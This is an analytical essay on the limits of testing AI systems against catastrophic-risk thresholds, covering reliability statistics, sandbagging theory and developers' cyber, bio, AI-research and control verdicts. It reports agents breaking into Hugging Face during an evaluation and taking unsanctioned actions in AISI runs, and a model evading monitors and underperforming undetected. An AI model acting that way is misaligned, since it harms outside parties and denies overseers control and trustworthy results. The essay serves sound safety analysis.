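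An observer with good reasons to trust the program could start from a more favourable belief and need less testing. But Littlewood and Strigini show that the conclusion then depends mostly on that prior belief. In one of their examples, engineers who want to claim a median time to failure of a million hours after only 1,000 hours of testing essentially have to believe the claim before they begin. Similarly, a developer that rules out loss of control after a few hundred tests is relying mostly on its prior beliefs about the model, so it should explain where those beliefs come from.

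Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a similar conclusion at NASA in the same year. They treated the software as a black box with a fixed probability of failure for each input. If it fails on one in a billion ten-hour flights, testers running one copy would wait about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years. Butler and Finelli add that the problem gets harder if the probability of failure changes over time.

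Past success with similar products doesn't help as much as one might hope. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has worked n times out of n. For an observer who starts with no information about how often it works, the expected chance that it works next time is

(n + 1) / (n + 2).

A company whose last ten models were all safe could therefore put the chance that the next one is safe at 11/12, or about 92%. Even this figure assumes that every model is equally likely to be safe. A company's next model is usually more capable than its last ten, so their record probably makes the new model look safer than it is.

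In some respects AI evaluators have a harder job than these engineers did. An aircraft's software can stay the same for years, while AI companies replace their models every few months, and evidence about an old model may not apply to the new one. Littlewood and Strigini raise the same concern about software repairs, which can introduce new faults. People may also deliberately search for inputs that make an AI model fail, whereas the bad weather and unusual combinations of inputs that aircraft software faces arise without anyone trying to make it fail.

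On the other hand, an AI developer might reasonably accept a limit much less strict than one in a billion. Faster computers have also made long tests more practical. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their earlier paper and agreed that engineers could now run very extensive simulated tests. They wrote that the main doubts then become whether the simulation is accurate and whether the program that marks each run as a pass or failure is reliable. If an AI evaluator's grader can't recognise some kinds of escape, it can record a million failed escape attempts when any number of them actually succeeded.

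Littlewood and Strigini also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. They meant that the limit depends on the system, the available evidence and how much confidence people want. They think engineers who can't demonstrate a very low failure rate should say so and let society decide whether to accept the risk. Some people in aviation had instead defended certification without tests for such low rates by arguing that those tests were infeasible. AI developers could easily make the same mistake if they treat the lack of a decisive test as a reason to rely on a weak one.

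### What the undecidability argument proves

There may be no general way to replace testing with a proof, based on a system's code, that the system will never cause harm. Alfonseca and colleagues argued this in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), using a classic result from computer science.

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can take every possible program and input and always determine correctly whether that program will eventually stop. To apply this to harm, suppose someone had a perfect harm checker. Given any program and input, it would always finish and correctly answer whether running the program would harm people. We could then use it to solve Turing's problem:

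- Take any program T and input I.
- Write a new program that simulates T on I without affecting anything outside, and then carries out some harmful action if the simulation stops.
- Give the new program to the harm checker.

The new program does harm exactly when program T stops, so a perfect harm checker could also determine whether T stops. Turing proved that no program can determine this for every T, so a perfect harm checker cannot exist.

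The proof assumes that programs can use unlimited time and memory, and that the checker must give a correct yes or no for every program and input. It also applies to an AI system that can run any program, if that system is assumed to have unlimited time and memory too. A real computer has finite memory, so in theory someone could follow it through every state it can reach, but in practice there would be far too many states to check.

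Undecidability also doesn't prevent proofs about particular programs. For example, we can easily prove that a program which prints one word and stops won't print two. A useful checker could return "safe" for programs it can prove safe and "unknown" for the rest, and a company could choose to run only the first group. The theorem shows that such a checker must sometimes return "unknown" or never finish, but it doesn't show that this must happen for any particular AI model.

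For current models, the more immediate obstacle is deciding what to prove. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. Someone might prove that a program never sends data through a particular connection, but nobody has a formal description of "human control" that covers the people, companies and computers a model might deal with. A proof about a narrow property could still be valuable, but someone would have to argue separately that the property prevents the outcome.

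### What the partition theory adds

Mahran's single-author preprint from October 2026 is more directly about testing. Mahran starts from which inputs a model and its evaluator can each tell apart. An agent's "partition" divides all inputs into groups, where each group contains inputs the agent can't tell apart. One partition is finer than another if it separates every pair of inputs that the other separates, and some additional pairs.

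The theory assumes that an agent's reply depends only on what the agent perceives of the input. It also assumes that the agent carries no memory from one question to the next and always gives the same reply to the same input. Mahran treats any random number the model uses as part of the input.

In his worked example, each input is a solution to a problem, with reasoning that is valid or flawed and a final answer from 0 to 9. The evaluator reads only the final answer. One model reads both parts but replies as if it had read only the answer, and another reads only the answer. Their replies are identical, so no question from this evaluator can reveal which model understands more. By contrast, a model that misreads every 8 as a 3 must give the same reply to two solutions that the evaluator sees as different, so it will get at least one wrong if the evaluator asks about both.

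Mahran proves general versions of both points. If a model draws every distinction that its evaluator draws, it can imitate any agent whose behaviour depends only on those distinctions. It can also pass any test the evaluator can grade, provided each question has an acceptable answer. But if a model can't distinguish two inputs that have no acceptable answer in common, it must fail on one of them. A test can therefore show that a model draws certain distinctions if the model passes, but it can show that the model is unable to draw them only if the model is cooperating.

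This problem goes beyond the usual warning about weak elicitation. With more effort, evaluators can expose a model that imitates a weaker one imperfectly, but if the imitation is exact, they can't distinguish the two by their behaviour, even with unlimited questions. Mahran concludes that a safety case built on behavioural tests alone has to assume that the model cooperates.

The result is less alarming than it may sound, because a model that gave exactly the same replies as a harmless one to every possible input would never cause harm through its replies, at least until someone retrained it. The danger comes from a model that imitates a weaker one during tests and then behaves differently in use. Mahran's theorems also hold for a narrower set of inputs, such as those in a test, but they then don't cover inputs outside that set. This brings back the earlier problem of how well the tests represent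 real use.

The theorems also show only that such imitation is possible. Mahran doesn't model whether a system could work out the right replies or would be inclined to give them. The detection result requires evaluators to probe every relevant pair of inputs, which they can't do in practice, and real models' perceptions are often a matter of degree. Distinguishing between inputs also doesn't imply any other ability, since a program that copies its input distinguishes every input from every other but may not be able to do anything else.

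The theory suggests that evaluators should add sources of evidence that the model can't influence. In the worked example, a second observer who reads the reasoning can establish that a cooperative model understands it, although an uncooperative model can still pretend not to understand. Evaluators could use system logs that the model can't edit to detect a false account of what it did. Fine-tuning and added noise may also help, because they change the model and the theorem applies only to a fixed one.

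### When failures on easy tasks are enough

Despite these arguments, we can sometimes rule out an outcome. GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, could not have evaded human control in any serious sense. We can know this without running three million trials, because GPT-2 couldn't follow a plan of even a few steps, and every way of evading control that people worry about requires at least that.

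The reasoning behind this is sound. Suppose every route to an outcome includes a certain step, and a test uses an easier version of that step. Then

P(outcome) ≤ P(necessary step) ≤ P(easier version).

If a model almost never succeeds at an easier version of the task, it can't cause the outcome more often than that. The test doesn't have to resemble the outcome closely, so evaluators don't have to recreate a real escape. This is why it was reasonable to argue that early models were unable to cause such outcomes.

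The bound holds only if the step is necessary, and the work on replication showed that this is hard to establish for any one skill. General weaknesses are better evidence than specific ones, because a model that loses track of any task within a few minutes will struggle with every complicated route, including those that nobody has listed. But developers are working to remove these general weaknesses, since they also make models less useful.

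The easier version must also be easy enough that failing it leaves a wide margin. In the Naptime example, better software raised the success rate 14-fold without any change to the model, so a tenfold margin would not have been enough. A model may also pick up a missing skill from instructions or examples it finds while it works. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a model that only just fails every component of a task might learn enough this way to complete it. Goemans and colleagues recommend thresholds conservative enough that a moderate improvement after release wouldn't make a model dangerous.

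METR's time horizons give a rough idea of how quickly such a margin can shrink. Suppose that evading control requires at least one task that would take a person a working month, or 167 hours. On the success curve from the earlier example, a model with a one-hour horizon would complete that task about 1.2% of the time, and one with a ten-hour horizon about 8% of the time. If horizons double every seven months, models would go from a one-hour to a ten-hour horizon in about two years.

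On the same curve, the chance falls to one in a million only when a task is about nine million times as long as the model's horizon. Nobody has data that far out on the curve, so the real chance could be much lower or higher. The calculation suggests that poor results on shorter tasks can show that success on a longer task is unlikely, but may not show that it is rare enough for a model that people use millions of times.

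Failures also become harder to interpret as models improve. When a weak model failed an easy hacking task, it usually failed similar programming tasks too, so inability was the obvious explanation. When a model that writes good software fails an easy hacking task, evaluators have to consider whether the model has learned to refuse such work, whether it is sandbagging, or whether the test is broken.

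Easy tests also go out of date quickly. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* gives the example of Lab-Bench, a biology test released in July 2024. By September OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on its questions about correcting laboratory instructions, against about 79% for human experts. In the same article Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, predicts that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". The article appears to date from when o1 was current, so that year has passed. Some inability arguments still hold, but companies increasingly say they cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold.

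A bound on today's model may also stop holding before the next round of testing. Developers look for "precursor" abilities that should appear before a dangerous one, and assume it is safe to continue until they see them. Barnett and Thiergart note that the gap between a precursor and the dangerous ability could be shorter than the time between tests. More frequent testing would help with that, but not if both abilities appeared together, as they could if a new way of running models improved both at once.

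### When restricted access is enough

A developer can also limit what a model can access. This closes off routes to escape and gives the model fewer chances, so fewer trials are needed. If only 1,000 sessions a year carry any risk of escape, then by the rule of three, it would take 3,000 clean trials to bring the 95% limit down to one expected escape a year. With a million such sessions, it would take three million.

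Butler and Finelli found a similar effect in ordinary software. If each test took a tenth of a second, checking their one-in-a-billion requirement would take 1.14 million years for a system that received ten inputs a second, but 16 days for one that received one input a month. They warned that engineers can't choose a slower rate for a flight-control system, and that each test usually takes longer on a slow system. AI developers have more freedom because they can decide how often a model gets administrator rights or an open internet connection.

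An argument based on restricted access depends on the restrictions as well as on the model's inability. Lawrence Chan of METR told the publication Transformer that this is a move from claiming that an AI can't do dangerous things to claiming that it can't do them while people are watching it very closely. Evaluators then have to test the restrictions and should assume that the model is trying to get past them. Redwood Research does this in its control evaluations, where people devise strategies for defeating the safeguards and check whether the model can carry them out.

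This kind of bound depends on the restrictions staying in place. It doesn't apply to a model whose weights anyone can download, and it stops applying if someone steals the weights. Barnett and Thiergart report that experts think a determined state could do this. The restrictions also have to work against the model itself. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from inside an evaluation in July 2026, so a developer shouldn't assume that a test environment designed to contain a capable model will do so.

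Doubts about the restrictions can easily outweigh the test results. Suppose the chance of escape is one in a million per session if a company's assumptions about its restrictions are correct. If there is a 5% chance that an assumption is wrong, and a 1% chance of escape per session when it is, the overall chance is about 500 in a million. Running more trials under the same assumptions would hardly change this figure. The company would do better to have outsiders attack the restrictions and check whether its staff follow them.

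Restricting access is probably the most promising way to get a useful bound for highly capable models, because it doesn't require them to be bad at anything. But the bound applies to only one deployment, and the company has to work it out again whenever it gives the model new tools or more time. The company will often want to make such changes, since a model that can do a month of skilled work is worth much more to customers when it can use their systems.

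## How have developers decided whether a threshold was crossed?

Developers release new models every few months, so they have to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold even when tests can't settle it. OpenAI and Anthropic made several of these decisions in 2025 and 2026. How firm their conclusions could be depended largely on how closely a test could safely approximate the outcome.

### Cyberattacks

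A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The exploit condition is that, with no human help, it can find flaws in "many" hardened critical systems, from minor flaws to the most serious, and turn them into working zero-day exploits. The attack condition is that, given only a broad goal, it can plan a new kind of cyberattack on a hardened target and carry it out from start to finish. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about, and hardened systems have extra protection against attack.

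OpenAI first said publicly on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. It reached this conclusion after a few days of internal test results, with advice from experts. The company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent. In *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

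Part of the evidence came from benchmarks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine. OpenAI suspects that this score is too high because Astra may have seen some of the flaws in training. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, but succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI therefore built a new set of 20 flaws that became public more recently. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two flaws that nobody had known about. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also includes these results, the last two from an outside security company, Irregular:

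| Test | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing programs without their source code, best of four tries | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Breaking software similar to OpenAI's internal systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| Finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| Long attack scenarios, solved at least once | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The expert-led tests came closest to the wording of the threshold. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra the source code of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, both in wide use, and asked it to find and exploit new flaws. They supervised for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the work. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on the browser. The specialists then realised this version lacked some of the protections in the public release, and Astra adapted the attack at their request in another 12 hours. It also gained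 full control of the operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's makers.

This is fairly direct evidence that Astra can break hardened software without human help. But it covers only two products, and the exploit condition concerns "many" critical systems. Even if OpenAI had picked the two at random from all such systems, two successes would be compatible, at the 95% level, with a success rate as low as 22% (0.22² ≈ 0.05). However, "many" refers to a number of systems, not a share, and if a few hundred products count as critical, 22% of them would be dozens.

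OpenAI did not choose the two products at random, so the inference depends more on how difficult they were to break. Security researchers study browsers and operating systems more closely than most software, and a model that can break them can probably break many weaker systems. The inference is less convincing for a power station's controllers or a bank's internal systems, where an attacker may have neither the source code nor a copy to practise on. Two of the three catastrophes that OpenAI considered for Astra involve such systems.

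Irregular's testers saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of their seven hardest challenges. Better elicitation may explain why OpenAI's results differed, since OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular's testers worked without access to the public internet. The two teams may also have different standards for what counts as "hardened".

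The evidence for the attack condition is weaker. Astra succeeded in 59% of its attempts at Irregular's long scenarios, but only 52% at short exercises in evading detection. OpenAI didn't specify in its announcement which condition Astra met. Meeting either is enough, so the company needed only the exploit condition, and its conclusion about that condition seems sound.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after announcing that the model met the threshold. By then the company was mainly deciding whether its safeguards were sufficient, which again required it to infer from test results what would happen in the real world. For example, when testers tried to trick Astra into helping with cyber misuse, it refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI relied on monitoring and restricted access to deal with the requests Astra didn't refuse.

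### Biological weapons

Anthropic has had to rely on indirect evidence for its biological weapons threshold, because nobody can test such a threshold by letting a model help make a weapon. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, in force from July 2026, sets two thresholds, the lower of which covers systems that could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophe.

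In May 2025 Anthropic activated a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for its model Claude Opus 4, including automated filters on what people ask the model and what it answers. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, evaluators had found that the model might help novices build a biological weapon. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said of a novice making something like a dangerous flu virus, "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". But Anthropic was fairly sure that the model didn't need the next level of safeguards, and said it had ruled out that need.

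Nine months later, the company still had no firm answer about the lower threshold. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that its models were in a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but it couldn't make a strong argument from those tests that the risk was high either. Anthropic had also supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends.

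Anthropic's later verdicts were firmer about the lower threshold, judging that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Anthropic also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of the higher threshold, which covers the development of novel weapons. A model reaches the higher threshold if it lets a well-funded team do what would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic's baseline is a world in which the best AI models are those of 2023. Nobody can run an experiment in that world now, so the comparison depends on experts' judgement.

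OpenAI had a similar problem with its Critical threshold for biology, which concerns experts creating a novel pathogen. It used four proxy tasks, in which Astra predicted the results of relatively low-risk laboratory experiments. Astra scored below the provisional pass mark on all four, including 0.40 on a task with a pass mark of 0.60 and 0.45 on one with a pass mark of 0.75. OpenAI wrote that choosing a pass mark was difficult for three of the four tasks, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. The low scores are reassuring only if the pass marks are set correctly and designing a pathogen requires the ability tested.

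These proxies can also fail because of flaws in the test's design. OpenAI retired an earlier test in which a model had to find the one protein in a set of five that would bind to a target. The models weren't told that only one would bind, but some versions in development worked it out from a label in the test environment.

### Acting on "cannot rule out"

OpenAI added safeguards for Astra in August 2026 before it knew whether the model had crossed the threshold, and Anthropic did the same for Claude Opus 4. A simple calculation shows when this makes sense. Let q be the probability that a model has crossed the threshold, K the cost of the safeguards, and L the harm they would prevent if it has. Ignoring any other benefits, the safeguards are worthwhile if

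qL > K, or equivalently q > K/L.

Suppose that, if a model has crossed the threshold, safeguards would prevent harm worth 50 times their cost. The company should then add them once the probability of a crossing exceeds 2%. It doesn't need to find out whether that probability is 10% or 60%, because it should add the safeguards in either case. When an outcome is severe and hard to test for, it is therefore much better to add safeguards when a crossing can't be ruled out than to wait for proof.

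The rule becomes harder to follow as safeguards get more expensive. Anthropic could add the ASL-3 safeguards alone at a reasonable cost, but it expected some protections for higher levels to be impossible without help from other companies and governments. It cites a RAND report on protecting model weights that describes the strictest security level, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible". If safeguards are that expensive or difficult, a company has a strong incentive to demand more evidence before acting, just as the potential harm grows.

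Acting because one "cannot rule out" that a threshold was crossed also does little to persuade others. Anthropic had hoped that when a model reached a threshold, the evidence would help it convince other companies and governments to act, but it reports that its own uncertainty made its case weak. A competitor with a lower estimate of q, or higher costs, could reasonably decide from the same results to do nothing.

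Anthropic responded by restructuring its policy in version 3, released in February 2026. The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't commit to following alone. Anthropic also stopped organising the higher thresholds around fixed safety levels. Under the new version, a developer should instead make a strong argument that its systems are safe. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, and acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

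This describes the problem honestly but leaves the company more discretion. Obsolete had already criticised Anthropic in 2025 for abandoning a promise to define the next level's thresholds and "warning sign evaluations" before training a model that needed ASL-3. Anthropic had published high-level thresholds by then but not the detailed evaluations. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic may have broken the promise because good tests are hard to write, but outsiders still lost a way to check its decisions.

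### AI research

Anthropic's threshold for AI research also has two conditions, either of which is enough to cross it. The substitution condition is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The acceleration condition is met if the company observes or expects AI capabilities improving at twice the previous rate, automation is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase, and further acceleration is likely.

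The previous rate means whichever is higher of the rate that Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. If g is the current rate, the doubling condition is

g ≥ 2 × max(g_expected, g_fastest).

This refers to overall progress, not to how much each researcher gets done. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. A year at double the rate would bring two ninefold gains, or 81-fold in total. Researchers who work twice as fast won't necessarily double the rate of progress, because it also depends on factors such as computing power for experiments.

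In February, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier threshold, but said that ruling out a crossing was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. An online essay, *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, reports that one experimental setup had sped up a test task 427-fold, far beyond the pass mark of 100. The essay objects that Anthropic's conclusion then rested mainly on a survey of 16 people inside the company.

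METR (2026) similarly thought that Anthropic's risk report from the same month did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research. METR considered the survey weak evidence because of its small sample, its wording and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. In METR's own trial, programmers had believed that AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it.

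Anthropic nevertheless gave the same verdict for several months. In July, it judged that Claude Opus 5 was not close to replacing its researchers and had not crossed the acceleration threshold. The estimated speed-up then rose quickly towards a doubling. Anthropic put it at 1.5 times or more in the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones). In a later card for a Haiku model, from another Anthropic line, the estimate was about 1.7 times.

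From mid-August to late October, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate uses an index that combines many benchmark scores, and it includes unreleased models. METR concluded that a faster increase in training compute had not caused the speed-up. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI.

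An estimate of 1.9 is close to 2, but several choices affect whether it counts as a doubling. If the fastest earlier rate was 10% higher than METR's baseline, the ratio falls to about 1.7. It also falls to about 1.7 if only AI's contribution counts and AI caused 80% of the additional progress. Anthropic's wording is looser on this point, requiring only that automation be a plausible and substantial cause. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, report METR's caveat that the acceleration may be limited to well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade. If work on messier problems has sped up less, overall progress in capabilities may not have doubled in pace.

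METR's researchers also had to make judgements that outsiders cannot check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster too, which would make some of the best evidence for this threshold also the most dangerous to publish.

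According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic wrote on 9 November that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A day later, in an amended prospectus for its stock-market listing, the company announced that it had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that these statements can both be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about the company's research as a whole.

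The words "or expect" in Anthropic's wording let the company rely on a forecast. A company that waits to observe a doubling needs months of data, by which time the acceleration has already happened. A forecast can shorten that delay, but it is easier to adjust than a measurement, and outsiders can't yet compare it with what happened. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

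OpenAI measures the same danger differently, so the two companies could reach different verdicts on identical models. It gives models pieces of research work, such as finding the bugs in 41 of its own past experiments, which had taken its researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78%, below the score OpenAI uses for its High level. These tasks are easier to repeat and check than an estimate of a company's pace, but they don't measure how much faster research is going. OpenAI also notes that improving a small training run doesn't show that a model can manage a frontier one.

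### Human control

Two incidents from July 2026 provide evidence about human control that an ordinary test could not have provided. In the first, OpenAI agents working on a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems. The attack took place on 11–13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). In the second, agents in AISI's cyber challenge took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

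Whether these incidents amount to a loss of control depends on the definition:

| Wording | Hugging Face | AISI's 10 runs |
|---|---|---|
| California: evading the developer's or user's control, with a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage | Evasion, arguably; harm on that scale, doubtful | Evasion, arguably; harm on that scale, doubtful |
| EU: people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Yes, if failing to direct it is enough | Yes, if failing to direct it is enough |
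| Google DeepMind: without more safeguards, the company can't rule out that a model significantly undermines human control | Probably | Probably |
| OpenAI, Tier 2: a model broadly matches experts on sustained work and reliably evades detection | Not shown | Not shown |

Under California's law, whether a threshold was crossed depends mainly on foreseeable harm. Neither incident is known to have caused anything close to 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But the law also covers risk, and someone could argue that agents able to break into a company that distributes AI models posed a foreseeable risk of much wider damage.

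It is also unclear how the state's rule on reporting deception would apply if agents had deceived their developer during such an evaluation, because the rule excludes behaviour that an evaluation was designed to elicit. OpenAI designed its evaluation to elicit exploits, but presumably not an attack on another company.

Whether the two incidents meet the EU's definition depends partly on how the word "or" is read. If people lose control once they can't do any one of the three things reliably, both incidents qualify, because the agents did things that nobody had authorised. If people have to lose all three abilities, AISI's incident doesn't qualify, because AISI's staff contained it within about an hour of discovering it. OpenAI could presumably have stopped its agents at any time too, but that ability was of limited use because OpenAI didn't know what they had done until a week later.

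The word "reliably" also has to be defined with a number. The agents stayed within bounds in about 92% of AISI's runs and took unsanctioned action in the other 8%. Most people would call that unreliable for a system with access to the open internet. But AISI had deliberately made the conditions permissive, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use.

The verdict is different for OpenAI's Tier 2 because that tier concerns evading detection. The better evidence here comes from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform on evaluations without the monitors noticing, and that it sometimes evaded them during certain acts of sabotage. OpenAI concluded that models of Astra's class could evade monitoring of their written reasoning under adversarial conditions. This is close to part of the Tier 2 description, but that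 description says "reliably", and Astra evaded the monitors only sometimes during sabotage.

These tests measured what Astra could do when instructed, whereas the agents in the incidents acted without being told to. OpenAI used the Hugging Face incident to build a test of propensity, with honeypots that let a model attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its assigned task. With production safeguards switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of tests and Astra in none. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI later added a warning that a lack of failures doesn't establish that a model will behave reliably in other settings. Astra may also have recognised that some of the tests were tests.

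Anthropic's definition of this danger is more specific about a model's surroundings. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage leading to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". Neither July incident establishes that a system met this description, and the same model could meet it inside an AI company but not elsewhere.

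Because "plausibly" sets a low bar, Anthropic mostly has to decide how large the risk is. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) supports its assessment with eight claims. These include claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent some of the possible harms. Another is that the company's threat modelling is sufficient. Like any inability argument, this claim depends on whether the company has missed a route to the outcome. Anthropic lists several limitations, including that models may be aware of evaluations more often than it believes.

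### Why lost control can't be demonstrated safely

OpenAI was able to show that Astra can break real software by letting it do so in a laboratory. The tests harmed nobody outside, and the software's makers learned about flaws they could fix. Some doubt remained about whether Astra could break "many" critical systems, but OpenAI could reduce that doubt by testing more products this way.

Testers can't test for loss of control this way, because they would have to let a model reach the point where they couldn't stop it, and that would cause the harm the test was supposed to predict. They can safely demonstrate parts of the outcome, such as evading a monitor or copying files, but someone then has to infer whether a model could combine them against people who are trying to stop it.

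Developers can partly avoid this problem for biological weapons by testing with harmless substitutes. The acceleration of AI research is easier to observe, because a company can measure its own progress without setting up a dangerous experiment. But the acceleration may increase the risk while the company is measuring it.

Accidents can provide some of the missing evidence about control. Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, so the incident is better evidence of propensity than a test in which evaluators give the instruction. But known accidents are a biased sample, because if a model evaded control well enough to stay hidden, there would be no incident report to study.

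A developer can therefore wait for a demonstration before announcing that a model has crossed a cyber threshold, provided it adds safeguards in the meantime. If it waits for the same proof for a loss-of-control threshold, it will act only after it has lost control. It therefore has to act when it cannot rule out that a model has crossed that threshold, using an estimate of q that no safe experiment can fully check.

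## Can the thresholds be rewritten as something measurable?

If no safe experiment can test whether a model could cause an outcome, a developer or government could base its threshold on something easier to measure. The simplest candidates are the computing power used in training and a model's skill at predicting text. Others are an explicit limit on risk, conditions on how a model runs, and a duty to show that safeguards work. With a good substitute, different evaluators would get the same answer, and a model that passed would be unlikely to cause the outcome. Most candidates meet one of these requirements much better than the other.

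### Training compute

Developers can calculate training compute from their own records, or estimate it before training begins. A common rule of thumb is

C ≈ 6ND,

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that are active for each token, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 has 80 billion active parameters. A model of that size would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations after about 21 trillion tokens, and California's 10^26 after about 208 trillion. Two auditors with the same records should get nearly the same result.

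Compute tracks ability much less well, because some developers get more out of it than others. In October 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, told staff that MAI-Base-2 performed better than the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol with a quarter of the training compute, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026). A base model is the model produced by pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. Outsiders can't check this claim, which a company is making about a rival. If it is right, a limit set between the two models' training compute would have blocked OpenAI's model and allowed a Microsoft model at least as good.

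A fixed threshold also allows more capable models every year. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, algorithms become three times as efficient. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after, which is close to the EU's figure. A government could keep lowering its threshold, but it would need some other measure of ability to know by how much.

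Training compute also doesn't account for most of what people do with a finished model, such as adding supporting software, which made GPT-4 Turbo much better at exploiting flaws. Compute is therefore a reasonable way to choose which models to examine, as Koessler and colleagues recommend, but a poor basis for concluding that a model can't evade control.

### How perplexity works

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a measure closer to ability. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argued that developers should use it to compare their models, and should agree on limits based on it and other measurements.

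A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next in a text. Its perplexity depends on the probabilities p₁, …, pₙ that it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

log-perplexity = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ).

Perplexity is the exponential of log-perplexity. Suppose a model gave the four tokens of a text probabilities of 50%, 25%, 80% and 10%. Their product is 0.01, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 100, or about 3.2, and the log-perplexity is about 1.15. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among roughly three equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0.

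Pachocki published the log-perplexities of OpenAI's base models on a sample of the company's own code, which OpenAI keeps out of the models' training data. The middle columns below assume natural logarithms, which are standard for this measure.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average (geometric) probability of the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
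| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50–51% | Further abilities, not yet known |
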